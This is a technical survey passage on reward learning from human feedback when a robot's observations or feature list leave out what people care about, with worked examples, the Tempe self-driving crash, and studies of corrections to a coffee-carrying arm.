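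Newer work also finds large effects, though not always from the same measurements. In *Acrobotics* (2025), blanking the foot-contact readings of a four-legged robot trained for parkour had a statistically significant effect on its performance. *MARG* (2025) compares six observation spaces for a legged robot crossing gaps, stepping stones and balance beams, and finds that both terrain measurements and privileged information contributed to performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026) reports that a robot handling flexible, cable-like objects learned better when it measured positions from its gripper instead of its base, although each version had only two runs.

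Training can make up for some missing measurements. *SCDP* (2026) describes a humanoid that walks without measuring its own velocity. It succeeded 1.4% of the time without a part of the method called mixed-observation training, and 74.2% of the time with that part alone. A memory of four steps was enough, and longer ones made performance worse.

All of these experiments measure how well a machine does a task that the designer has already defined. They are good evidence that the choice of observations affects competence, but they don't test whether that choice leaves out anyone's interests.

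### Inferring values from incomplete records

A program that infers a reward from people's behaviour can miss some interests, because those people may have known things that nobody recorded. Suppose doctors in the blood pressure example always give the right treatment, but the records leave out blood pressure. Among patients with identical records, three-quarters received B and a quarter received A. As Benac and colleagues point out, conventional IRL might infer that B has a higher reward and that doctors are wrong 25% of the time.

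Under the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, choosing B three times as often as A implies that B is worth about 1.1 points more, since e to the power 1.1 is about 3. A program that maximises this reward gives everyone B. The doctors' rule served both groups of patients, but the formula represents it as a preference for B with some careless mistakes. More records of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

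Benac and colleagues developed a method that measures how much information would have to be missing for the experts' decisions to make sense. It gives each patient n a personal adjustment to a shared reward:

rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σₖ κₖ(x) × zₙₖₐ

Here x is the recorded information and a is a treatment. The method places reference points among the recorded measurements, and κₖ(x) is close to 1 near point k and falls to 0 further away. zₙₖₐ is how much the reward for treatment a changes for patient n near point k. The amount of missing information for a patient is the sum of the absolute values of that patient's z values.

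The method first fits the shared reward with every z set to zero, which is ordinary IRL. It then freezes that reward and fits the personal adjustments, with a penalty that keeps them as small as possible. Because the reward is frozen, the adjustments explain only what the recorded data could not.

The researchers tested this on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real intensive-care records. Accuracy is how often the model chose the same action as the expert. For navigation, the table includes only the places where the hidden information matters.

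| Task and available information | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
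| Cancer, all but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

In the simplest navigation task, an agent moves to a central square and then turns left or right according to a hidden variable, while the learner receives only the agent's position. Outside that square, ordinary IRL matched the expert almost perfectly. The estimate of missing information behaved as it should, barely changing when a second turn depended on the same hidden variable and roughly doubling when it depended on a separate one.

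The intensive-care data covered 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors chose between no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluids, or both. With only the time as input, the estimate was 13.66. Adding weakly predictive measurements hardly changed it, to 13.56, but adding all 14 clinical variables reduced it to 5.63. The method's estimate therefore seems to depend on whether the records contain the information doctors base decisions on, not on the number of variables.

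The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the program fits the adjustments to each patient's own treatment history and, with enough freedom to adjust, could reproduce any series of decisions. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative, but they are comparable only within a task, since they depend on settings such as how strongly the model favours the best action.

The method also assumes that the experts act near-optimally. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, it counts the difference as missing information. The remaining 5.63 could reflect bedside assessments that never reached the database, or doctors who were inconsistent or wrong, and the method can't distinguish between these. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that people who trust the records more than the doctors might prefer the conventional explanation, so someone has to decide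 which to trust before the program can infer any values.

### The Tempe crash

A machine's software often sorts sensor readings into categories before another part, the planner, decides what to do. Those categories are part of the planner's observations, and they can carry a designer's assumptions.

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving software was an engineered pipeline without a learned reward, but its design illustrates the same problem.

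The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its category, such as continuing along a lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal unless near a crosswalk. Whenever an object's category changed, the software ignored its past positions.

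| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
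| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds. For most of that time, though, the software caused aliasing by giving the planner a description that would also have fitted a parked object or a cyclist riding along the next lane.

The NTSB states that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and gives this as a reason why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to more precise passages, the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, although the quoted sentence suggests otherwise. It might predict that someone would cross mid-block if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and measured their velocity, but it did not assign crossing there as a goal.

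This design is based on the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. Arizona law required her to use one, but laws don't reliably predict where people walk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and their training covered this. So people at the company knew about a risk that the list of goals left out.

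The assumption was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and noted that the pedestrian was probably impaired by drugs. The software held back braking for one second after it recognised the emergency. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations.

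After the crash, Uber made mid-block crossing a possible goal and kept an object's past positions when its category changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber tested these changes together with others, so the simulation doesn't show how much the new goal contributed.

### When more observations make things worse

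De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) show in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that extra information can make a machine perform worse, so measuring as much as possible is not always best. They studied *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from observations. A policy can learn to rely on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them, and then fail when the two no longer occur together.

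*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) gives two well-known examples. A driving policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a policy that receives a history of observations can learn to repeat its previous action. If an expert repeats the last action 95% of the time, a policy that always does so is 95% accurate but never starts a turn. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. If the cup always sits next to a bowl during teaching, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

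De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to learn policies for many possible sets of causes, then find the right set by trying policies out or asking the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets one misleading cue, the previous action, so it can train a policy without trial runs. Researchers still disagree about the diagnosis, and some blame *covariate shift*, in which a policy's own mistakes lead it into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls the problem "a standing hazard" and concludes that each form of it has so far needed its own fix or costly extra help from the expert.

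Deleting the misleading measurement is the simplest fix, but it can also remove information the policy needs. A driving policy without access to the car's speed can't learn that a stopped car stays stopped, but it also can't brake earlier when the car is going faster. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the same point about robots that follow spoken or written instructions, noting that another task may need an input that was permanently discarded. It describes a compromise in which a robot ignores its wrist camera only while its gripper is closed.

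Changing the demonstrations can reduce causal confusion without removing any measurements. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour, so the robot could learn to choose the motion by colour. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Causal confusion therefore justifies checking which measurements a policy relies on, but it is a weak reason to leave out one that protects somebody.

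Practical limits also affect the choice of observations. Kim and Ha note that sensors have to fit a robot's budget and the space on its body. Some quantities that are directly available in a simulator, such as a robot's exact position in the world, have to be estimated on real hardware.

Privacy is harder to settle, because a sensor records the same people it protects. A robot arm in a kitchen has to detect people to keep its distance from them, and a camera would also record visitors who never agreed to it. A simple distance sensor is less intrusive and would be enough for a rule about staying away from people. But it might give the same readings for a child and an adult, so a family that wanted the arm to be more careful around children would have to accept a sensor that reveals more about everyone in the room.

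## Why can more feedback not repair a missing feature?

Suppose the kitchen arm can locate everyone in the room, but its reward basis has no feature for distance to a person. People can still demonstrate good motions, push the arm away, or choose between recordings of its movements. But with the standard learning methods, no amount of this feedback can teach the arm to keep its distance, and a short piece of algebra shows why.

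### The argument

Let Φ(ξ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory ξ. Suppose two trajectories for the coffee-carrying arm, ξ₁ and ξ₂, have the same totals for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, but ξ₁ passes 60 centimetres from a person's face and ξ₂ passes 10 centimetres from it. No feature measures distance to the face, so Φ(ξ₁) = Φ(ξ₂).

Now a person demonstrates ξ₁. Under the noisy-rationality model, the probability of this demonstration is

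P(ξ₁ | w) = exp(β × w · Φ(ξ₁)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every trajectory the person could have chosen. Putting ξ₂ in place of ξ₁ leaves the value unchanged, whatever w is. The robot revises its beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each w by this number, so it ends up with the same beliefs whether the person demonstrated the careful motion or the careless one. A thousand demonstrations make no difference, because the robot only multiplies a thousand such numbers together.

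For pairwise comparisons, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the same formula applied to a choice between two options:

P(person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × w · (Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂))))

When the features are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half for every w. If the person picks ξ₁ a thousand times, every w gets the same likelihood, one half to the power 1,000, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

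The general claim requires the learner's model of feedback to depend on behaviour only through its features, so that the probability of any response is a function of w and the options' feature totals. Replacing a trajectory with another that has the same totals then leaves every likelihood unchanged, for any prior, any β and any amount of feedback. No weights could represent a preference between two such trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, because w · Φ(ξ₁) = w · Φ(ξ₂) for every w.

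Using a different kind of feedback does not get around this. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows that for a perfectly rational teacher, demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all reduce to constraints of one form:

w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

If the totals are equal, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which rules out nothing. The kinds of feedback do differ in how well they narrow down the weights. Demonstrations did this best when there were five of each kind, and comparisons did it best when feedback was unlimited.

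The same paper proves that it can be impossible to learn how much a listed feature matters if that feature never varies in the robot's surroundings. In a kitchen where every route passes the laptop at the same distance, no feedback reveals how much the laptop matters. This problem is easy to confuse with a missing feature, but teaching in a second kitchen can solve it. A second kitchen can't teach the robot how much distance to a person matters, because that feature is not on its list.

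Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the principle more generally. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them, and anything computed from an ambiguous intermediate result inherits the ambiguity. The arm's program introduces the ambiguity when it reduces each trajectory to Φ. The original data were clear enough that an engineer who watched the recordings next to the thousand choices would see at once what the person wanted.

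The engineer could also notice that something was wrong from the probabilities alone, because a thousand identical choices are extremely improbable under every w. But the usual update only compares settings of w with each other, and they all explain the choices equally badly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) criticizes Bayesian methods in general for weighing which hypothesis is correct without considering whether any of them is.

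*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tests for missing features in a simulation where a person gives orders and a robot may override them. A robot with the right features can nearly always find weights that make a given order, taken alone, the best one. If it often can't, it is probably missing features. The simulated robot obeyed its first ten orders while running this test on each, and kept obeying if the results were poor. Without the test, a robot that was missing features could do worse than one that always obeyed, and adding the test improved its results. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm than missing ones. The test can show that a feature is missing, but not which one.

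### Teaching risk

Some missing features matter more than others. Haug and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the *teaching risk*. They assume that the true reward is w* · φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1, and that the learner receives A · φ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A may keep some features and drop others, or combine several into one. Moving along some directions in feature space therefore changes nothing the learner sees.

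Suppose a teacher demonstrates a policy and the learner matches its feature expectations perfectly, as far as the learner can see. Let d be the true difference between the two policies' feature expectations. Then A · d = 0, so d lies entirely in the erased directions. Split w* into a part perpendicular to all of those directions and a part that lies within them, w_erased. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to w* · d, which leaves

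|w* · d| = |w_erased · d| ≤ length of w_erased × length of d

The teaching risk, ρ (rho), is the length of w_erased, the projection of the true weights onto what the learner cannot see. It ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that matters, to 1, when it sees none of it.

Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 on distance to the laptop and 0.8 on distance to people, but the learner has only the first feature. The erased direction is the second axis, so w_erased is (0, 0.8) and the risk is 0.8. If one policy has feature expectations (3, 3) and another has (3, 1), the learner cannot distinguish them because the first value is 3 for both. Their true values are 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The gap of 1.6 equals the risk of 0.8 times the distance of 2 between the policies' feature expectations, so the inequality holds with equality.

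The definition also covers features that a designer has merged, such as a single collision count for people and posts. The erased direction then represents hitting one more person and one fewer post, which leaves the count unchanged. The risk is the difference between the two true weights divided by √2. If hitting a person is ten times as bad as hitting a post, the weights have sizes of about 0.995 and 0.0995, and merging the features gives a risk of 0.63. Leaving out posts would give a risk of only 0.10. By this measure, a designer limited to one collision feature should count people and ignore posts.

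### A perfect demonstration and its mirror image

Haug and colleagues use a row of five cells to show that a flawless demonstration can mislead badly. From left to right, the cells are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then alternate between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 per step.

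The learner observes only whether the agent is in the central cell. An agent following the best policy passes through the centre once if it starts there or to the left, and never if it starts to the right. The mirror-image policy goes to the left end and alternates between the first two cells, earning −0.75 per step. Averaged over the starting cells, it visits the centre as often and as early as the best policy does. The two policies therefore have the same expectations for the feature the learner observes, so a learner that matches the demonstration perfectly may end up with either. Since the central cell's true weight is zero, the teaching risk is 1.

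A teacher who knows about this limitation can protect against the worst outcome by demonstrating behaviour that is less than optimal. If the teacher goes to the centre and alternates between it and the cell to its right, the learner may copy that, which earns 0.25 per step, or its mirror image, which earns −0.25. But this requires the teacher to know what the learner cannot see, and a person pushing a robot arm in a kitchen usually doesn't know that.

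### The performance bound

Real learners match demonstrations only approximately. If the learner's visible feature expectations come within ε of the teacher's, Haug and colleagues prove that

true gap in value < ε / σ + ρ × D

D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a direction perpendicular to the ones it erases. Dividing by σ converts an error in the learner's view into an error in the true features.

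More demonstrations can bring ε close to zero, but they don't affect ρ or D, so the second term stays the same size. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows a similar result for learning from comparisons. The learner estimates hidden parts of the state with an imperfect model, which makes its feature totals slightly wrong. More comparisons shrink one term of the error bound toward zero, but the term for the imperfect model remains.

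These are upper bounds, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Haug and colleagues gave learners randomly restricted views of a grid with 100 features and had them imitate an optimal policy. Results varied less when the risk was lower, as the theory suggests, but learners often did well even at fairly high risk. They did best when the discount factor was close to 1, because they then only needed to recognise some rewarding place, even a distant one. This is encouraging for tasks with many good outcomes, but less so for the arm, which has to avoid one particular thing that it has no feature for.

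### Does the right behaviour look wrong?

Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, with no corners. When that assumption holds, a good demonstrator will always seem to be making mistakes, and an engineer could treat this as a warning.

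Suppose, in the example with the laptop and the person, that the achievable pairs form a disc of radius 3 centred on (3, 3). The best point for weights (0.6, 0.8) is (4.8, 5.4). A learner whose only feature is the first number would choose (6, 3) if its weight were positive and (0, 3) if it were negative. It can choose the best policy only if the weight is zero, in which case all policies tie.

Suppose the achievable pairs form a square from (0, 0) to (6, 6). The best policy reaches (6, 6), which has a true value of 8.4. The learner sees only the first number, and 6 is the highest it can be, so this policy looks optimal. But a policy that reaches (6, 0) looks just as good to the learner, even though its true value is 3.6.

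*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes policies by how often they visit each combination of state and action. With finitely many states and actions, these visit frequencies satisfy a finite list of linear constraints, so the possible frequencies form a flat-sided shape with corners. Feature expectations are weighted sums of the frequencies, so they also form a flat-sided shape, like the square. At a corner, a cone of rewards has the same best policy, and the learner may be able to express some of those rewards.

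The proposition's conclusion can still hold in a finite problem, as it does in the row of five cells. There, a positive weight on the centre favours staying near it, a negative weight favours staying away, and the best policy does neither. But the conclusion isn't guaranteed, which weakens any test based on how well a model fits. Poor fit suggests that something is missing, but a learner can fit perfectly and still choose (6, 0).

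### Credit to the wrong feature

Two motions of a real arm almost never have exactly the same feature totals. So when a person reacts to something missing from the reward's feature list, some listed feature has usually changed as well, and the learner adjusts that feature's weight.

The standard update for corrections, which Bobu and colleagues give in terms of costs, shows how this happens:

new weights = old weights − α × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(original))

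where α sets the size of the step. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body and the push also lowers it slightly. Distance to the person isn't in Φ, so the only change that enters the formula is the smaller distance to the table. The robot raises the cost of being far from the table, and from then on it moves lower.

Statisticians call the error that remains with many data points *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose a person rates motions by 0.6 times the distance to the laptop plus 0.8 times the distance to their body, and the robot fits a straight line using only the laptop distance. If each extra centimetre from the laptop comes with an average of δ extra centimetres from the person, the fitted weight approaches 0.6 + 0.8δ as ratings accumulate. The error, 0.8δ, is the effect of the omitted feature times its link to the included one. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual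 Image Generation* (2025) derives this formula for a different subject, measurements taken from images.

| Extra distance from the person per extra centimetre from the laptop | Fitted weight on distance to the laptop |
|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.0 |
| 0 cm | 0.6 |
| −0.75 cm | 0 |
| −1 cm | −0.2 |

In the last row, the person sits where the arm can avoid the laptop only by moving toward them. The robot infers that they want the arm close to the laptop, although they care about the laptop just as much as in the other rows.

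Correlation between two listed features is a much milder problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers chatbot answers that people judge on two qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions. A comparison shows how people weigh the two qualities only if each answer is better on one of them. If the qualities follow a bell curve and have correlation r, this happens with probability 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, which is 50% when r is 0 and about 14% when r is 0.9. A high correlation therefore slows learning, but more comparisons still help. Similarly, Merker and colleagues point out that if a demonstrator pays no attention to a feature, every value of its weight fits the demonstrations equally well. Their robot can then ask about that feature, because it is on the list.

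Sometimes the missing information is about the situation. Suppose a family wants the arm to keep well away when a child is in the room and to work quickly otherwise, but no feature indicates whether a child is there. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such information *hidden context* and proves that standard preference learning combines the conflicting judgements that result using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. The arm would learn a single compromise that depended on how many of the comparisons were made with a child in the room.

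### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis it considers, but if none of them is true, this often doesn't prevent it from becoming overconfident in one.

Suppose every comparison offers one motion that is a unit farther from the laptop and another that is a unit farther from the person. With true weights of 0.6 on distance to the laptop and 0.8 on distance to the person, and β = 1, the first motion scores 0.2 less, so the person chooses it 45% of the time. The robot's model allows only two hypotheses, a weight of +0.2 or −0.2 on distance to the laptop. After 100 comparisons with a typical split of 45 to 55, the odds are about 7 to 1 for −0.2. After 1,000 comparisons at the same split, they are about 500 million to 1. The robot then assigns almost all probability to the hypothesis that the person wants the arm near the laptop, and its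 predictions match the person's choice rate because a weight of −0.2 also implies 45%.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a learner's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much richer models, in which beliefs gather around the best available predictors, meaning the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's true probability and the probability the hypothesis gave it.

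Berk also showed that the set can contain several hypotheses and that beliefs need not settle on one of them. Suppose a person chooses each of two motions half the time, and the robot's only hypotheses predict that the person will choose the first motion 25% or 75% of the time. Both hypotheses fit equally badly. Each choice shifts the odds between them by a factor of 3, so if one motion has been chosen eight more times than the other, a typical gap after 100 choices, the odds exceed 6,000 to 1. Later choices can reverse the gap and make the robot favor the other hypothesis just as strongly. Including a weight of zero, which predicts 50%, would avoid this, so very coarse lists of weights carry an extra risk.

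*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a recent review, notes that collecting more data generally cannot reduce the effects of a wrong model. The learner's stated uncertainty also loses its usual meaning, so a 95% interval need not contain even the least bad value in 95% of repeated samples. One common remedy is to give each observation less weight, which slows the growth of misplaced confidence, but with enough data the learner still ends up at the same least bad hypothesis.

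Missing features are only one cause of such errors. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that models her as planning optimally, apart from random slips, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the learner treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimates return roughly to where they started. Another feature wouldn't help, because the reward already has a term for finishing the task. The learner would have to include a better model of how people procrastinate. A version that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

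### Where the argument stops applying

Sometimes a missing feature does little damage. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. This can happen because the missing feature has a small true weight, which makes the teaching risk low, or because behaviour in the task hardly affects the feature. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes an experiment of the second kind. The researchers set three reward weights to 1, choosing the ones their data were least informative about. The true values were 8, 3 and 8, yet performance barely dropped. The teaching risk alone would not reveal this, because it depends on how much a feature matters but not on how much policies differ in it.

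A correlated feature can also stand in for the missing one, as long as the correlation lasts. The fitted weight of 1.0 in the table's first row is right as long as moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it half as far from the person. If the owner rearranges the kitchen and the link becomes −0.5, the right weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot gives the laptop five times the right weight. The owner may not suspect that the change has made the robot's training out of date. Engineers often handle changed conditions by reweighting old data to resemble the new setting, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that omitting relevant variables can bias this adjustment too.

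The algebra assumes that Φ stays fixed, but some feedback can change it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* revises the features using spoken or written corrections and sets their weights using demonstrations. The standard learner registers a push on the arm only as a change in the existing feature totals, but a person who says "stay away from my face" names the missing feature.

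## What does a robot do when it is corrected about something it cannot represent?

A robot's program can only infer what a person means by a push, and most programs never tried. Robot arms near people usually run on *impedance control*, in which the arm gives way like a spring while someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued that this wastes information, because people often push a robot on purpose when it is doing something wrong.

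Their program turns a push into new weights while the task is still under way. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the endpoints fixed, and treats the bent path as the one the person wanted. It then looks for weights that make the bent path much cheaper than the original without straying far from the current weights. In terms of costs, it minimises

w · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)) + |w − old weights|² / 2α

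The minimum gives the new weights, which equal the old weights minus α × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)). The robot then plans a new path with them. When the right feature is missing, this update makes the robot attribute the push to the wrong one.

The method works well when the right feature is on the list. In a user study, ten people corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. The reward had a feature for each of these faults. People spent less time and effort pushing an arm that learned from their corrections than one that used only impedance control. But Losey and colleagues assume that the designer or the user supplies the relevant features.

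### A push to level the cup

Bobu and colleagues tried the same update on an arm that could learn how much distance to the table mattered but had no feature for the cup's angle. A person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. It is hard to twist a seven-jointed arm without also raising or lowering its hand, and the update could use only the change in height. The weight on distance to the table took on values the person never intended, and the arm's path oscillated.

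Suppose the weight on distance to the table is 0.5 and α is 0.2. A person pushes the arm to level the cup, but the push also lifts the hand, which raises the distance-to-table total from 8 to 9. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.2 × (9 − 8) = 0.3, so the arm now travels higher, with the cup still tilted. If the person pushes the arm back down, the weight rises again, and the next attempt to level the cup lowers the weight again.

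People also accidentally change features that are on the list. Losey and colleagues reduce the resulting unintended learning by updating only the feature that the push changed most. They tested this restriction on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it toward their own body. On average, this person had to correct the arm during 5.24 time steps with the ordinary update and 3.56 with the restricted one.

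The restriction doesn't help with a missing feature, because the program still picks one of the features on its list. When the list has only one adjustable feature, as in the cup example, the two updates are identical. With a longer list, the program has more wrong features to choose from. For example, according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture.

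*StROL* (Mehta et al., 2023) adds a learned term to the robot's weight update, so that clumsy pushes still lead to weights that were likely beforehand. The designer supplies those prior probabilities and a model of how people push. This should make the robot more tolerant of clumsiness, but the prior doesn't include preferences the designer never thought of.

### Was there an easier push?

Bobu and colleagues' remedy relies on people not wasting effort when they correct the robot. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes down on the arm, so a person who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the arm only a little probably wanted something else.

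For each push u, the program computes the features of the bent path. It then searches for the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same features. The gap between the two efforts gives an estimate of β, the confidence parameter that many methods fix in advance:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

k is the number of forces that make up a push, one for each of the arm's seven joints, and λ sets how strongly people avoid effort. In an example with λ = 1, the gentlest push that lowers the hand by a certain amount has a squared effort of 9. If the person pushes almost straight down, with a squared effort of 10, the estimate is 7 / 2 = 3.5. If they push hard sideways and lower the hand by the same amount, with a squared effort of 59, the estimate is 7 / 100 = 0.07.

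The formula gives the β that makes the observed push most probable, an estimate Bobu and colleagues call *situational confidence*. A high β makes wasted effort very improbable, while a low β spreads the probability over many different pushes.

The program next converts the estimate into a probability that the correction is explainable, meaning that the person was correcting something on the list. To do this, the researchers collected corrections whose purpose they knew and fitted one curve to the estimates from explainable corrections and another to the estimates from the rest. If a new estimate is four times as common among explainable corrections, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability is 4/5. The program also takes into account how well the change in features fits each possibility. With the resulting probability p, the update becomes

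new weights = old weights − α × p × (Φ(corrected) − Φ(original))

If p is 1, this is the ordinary update, and if p is 0, the weights don't change. In the example with the tilted cup, a p of 0.1 would move the weight from 0.5 to 0.48 rather than to 0.3.

This is consistent with the argument that feedback cannot reveal a missing feature to a learner that receives only feature totals. The effort behind a push is not one of those totals, so it can show that something is wrong, though not what the person wanted.

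Fitting the second curve during calibration requires corrections about features that the robot lacks, so the designer must already have some missing features in mind. Bobu and colleagues collected such corrections by withholding features on purpose. A designer who has never thought about people's faces would have to calibrate on other omissions and hope that pushes away from a face look similar to those corrections. If one setting in the formula is much too high or too low, the program learns from every push, as before. The researchers could not yet automate the calibration.

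Demonstrations need a different calculation because the person moves the arm from start to finish, so there is no planned path to compare with. The program considers every combination of the nineteen weight settings and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. If no weights make the demonstration look like a good attempt, the probability moves to the lowest values of β, where a demonstration hardly changes the robot's estimate of the weights.

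### Demonstrations in four scenarios

The twelve people who guided the coffee-carrying arm gave demonstrations in four scenarios, always with the same three features on the robot's list.

| What people tried to do | Result from one demonstration | Result from all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Right weights with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 people | Right weights, with β around 1 |
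| Keep the cup away from their body | No weights favoured, lowest confidence | The same, more strongly |
| The same, with the person in a different place | High confidence in the laptop for some people, no weights favoured for others | Low confidence, with the laptop slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Several weights favoured, no clear winner | Right weights, with fairly high confidence |

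The first two rows show the results the researchers hoped for. In the first, two people had passed too close to the laptop, so the combined β was only about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration.

The third row is the most worrying. When the person was in a different place, some paths that avoided their body also stayed well away from the laptop. From such a path, the program inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Confidence measures how well some weighting of the listed features fits the behaviour, so it can be high even when the explanation is wrong.

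Other people ignored the laptop in their demonstrations and took the shortest path around their own bodies, so combining all twelve demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. Demonstrations in a household may vary less. If one person always sits in the same chair next to the same laptop, every demonstration may have the same flaw, and the robot would have no reason to lower its confidence. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot may still do the task acceptably by relying on the laptop feature, but only until someone moves the laptop.

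The fourth row is different because distance to the table was on the list. The feature adds up the distance at every point of the path, so the best motion drops straight to the tabletop and then slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as a person normally would. Low confidence can therefore mean that the designer's formula for a feature differs from what people have in mind, even though the feature has the right name.

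### Corrections by hand

Another twelve people each made single corrections to a moving arm that did not learn. They adjusted its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues calculated what β would have been if the robot had represented different subsets of these features, so the same push could be explainable in one calculation and not in another.

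The estimates were close to zero for unexplainable corrections and significantly higher for explainable ones (p = 0.0017), where they varied widely because some people push more accurately than others. Even unexplainable pushes changed the listed features considerably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that people did not intend to teach it.

The researchers then tested the whole method in a user study, again with twelve participants. Ten had a technical background, and none had used the robot before. In a two-by-two design, the arm either learned from every push in full or scaled its learning by the estimated confidence, and the feature that needed correcting was either on its list or missing from it. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants first watched the faulty motion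 and the desired one, so everyone was aiming for the same result.

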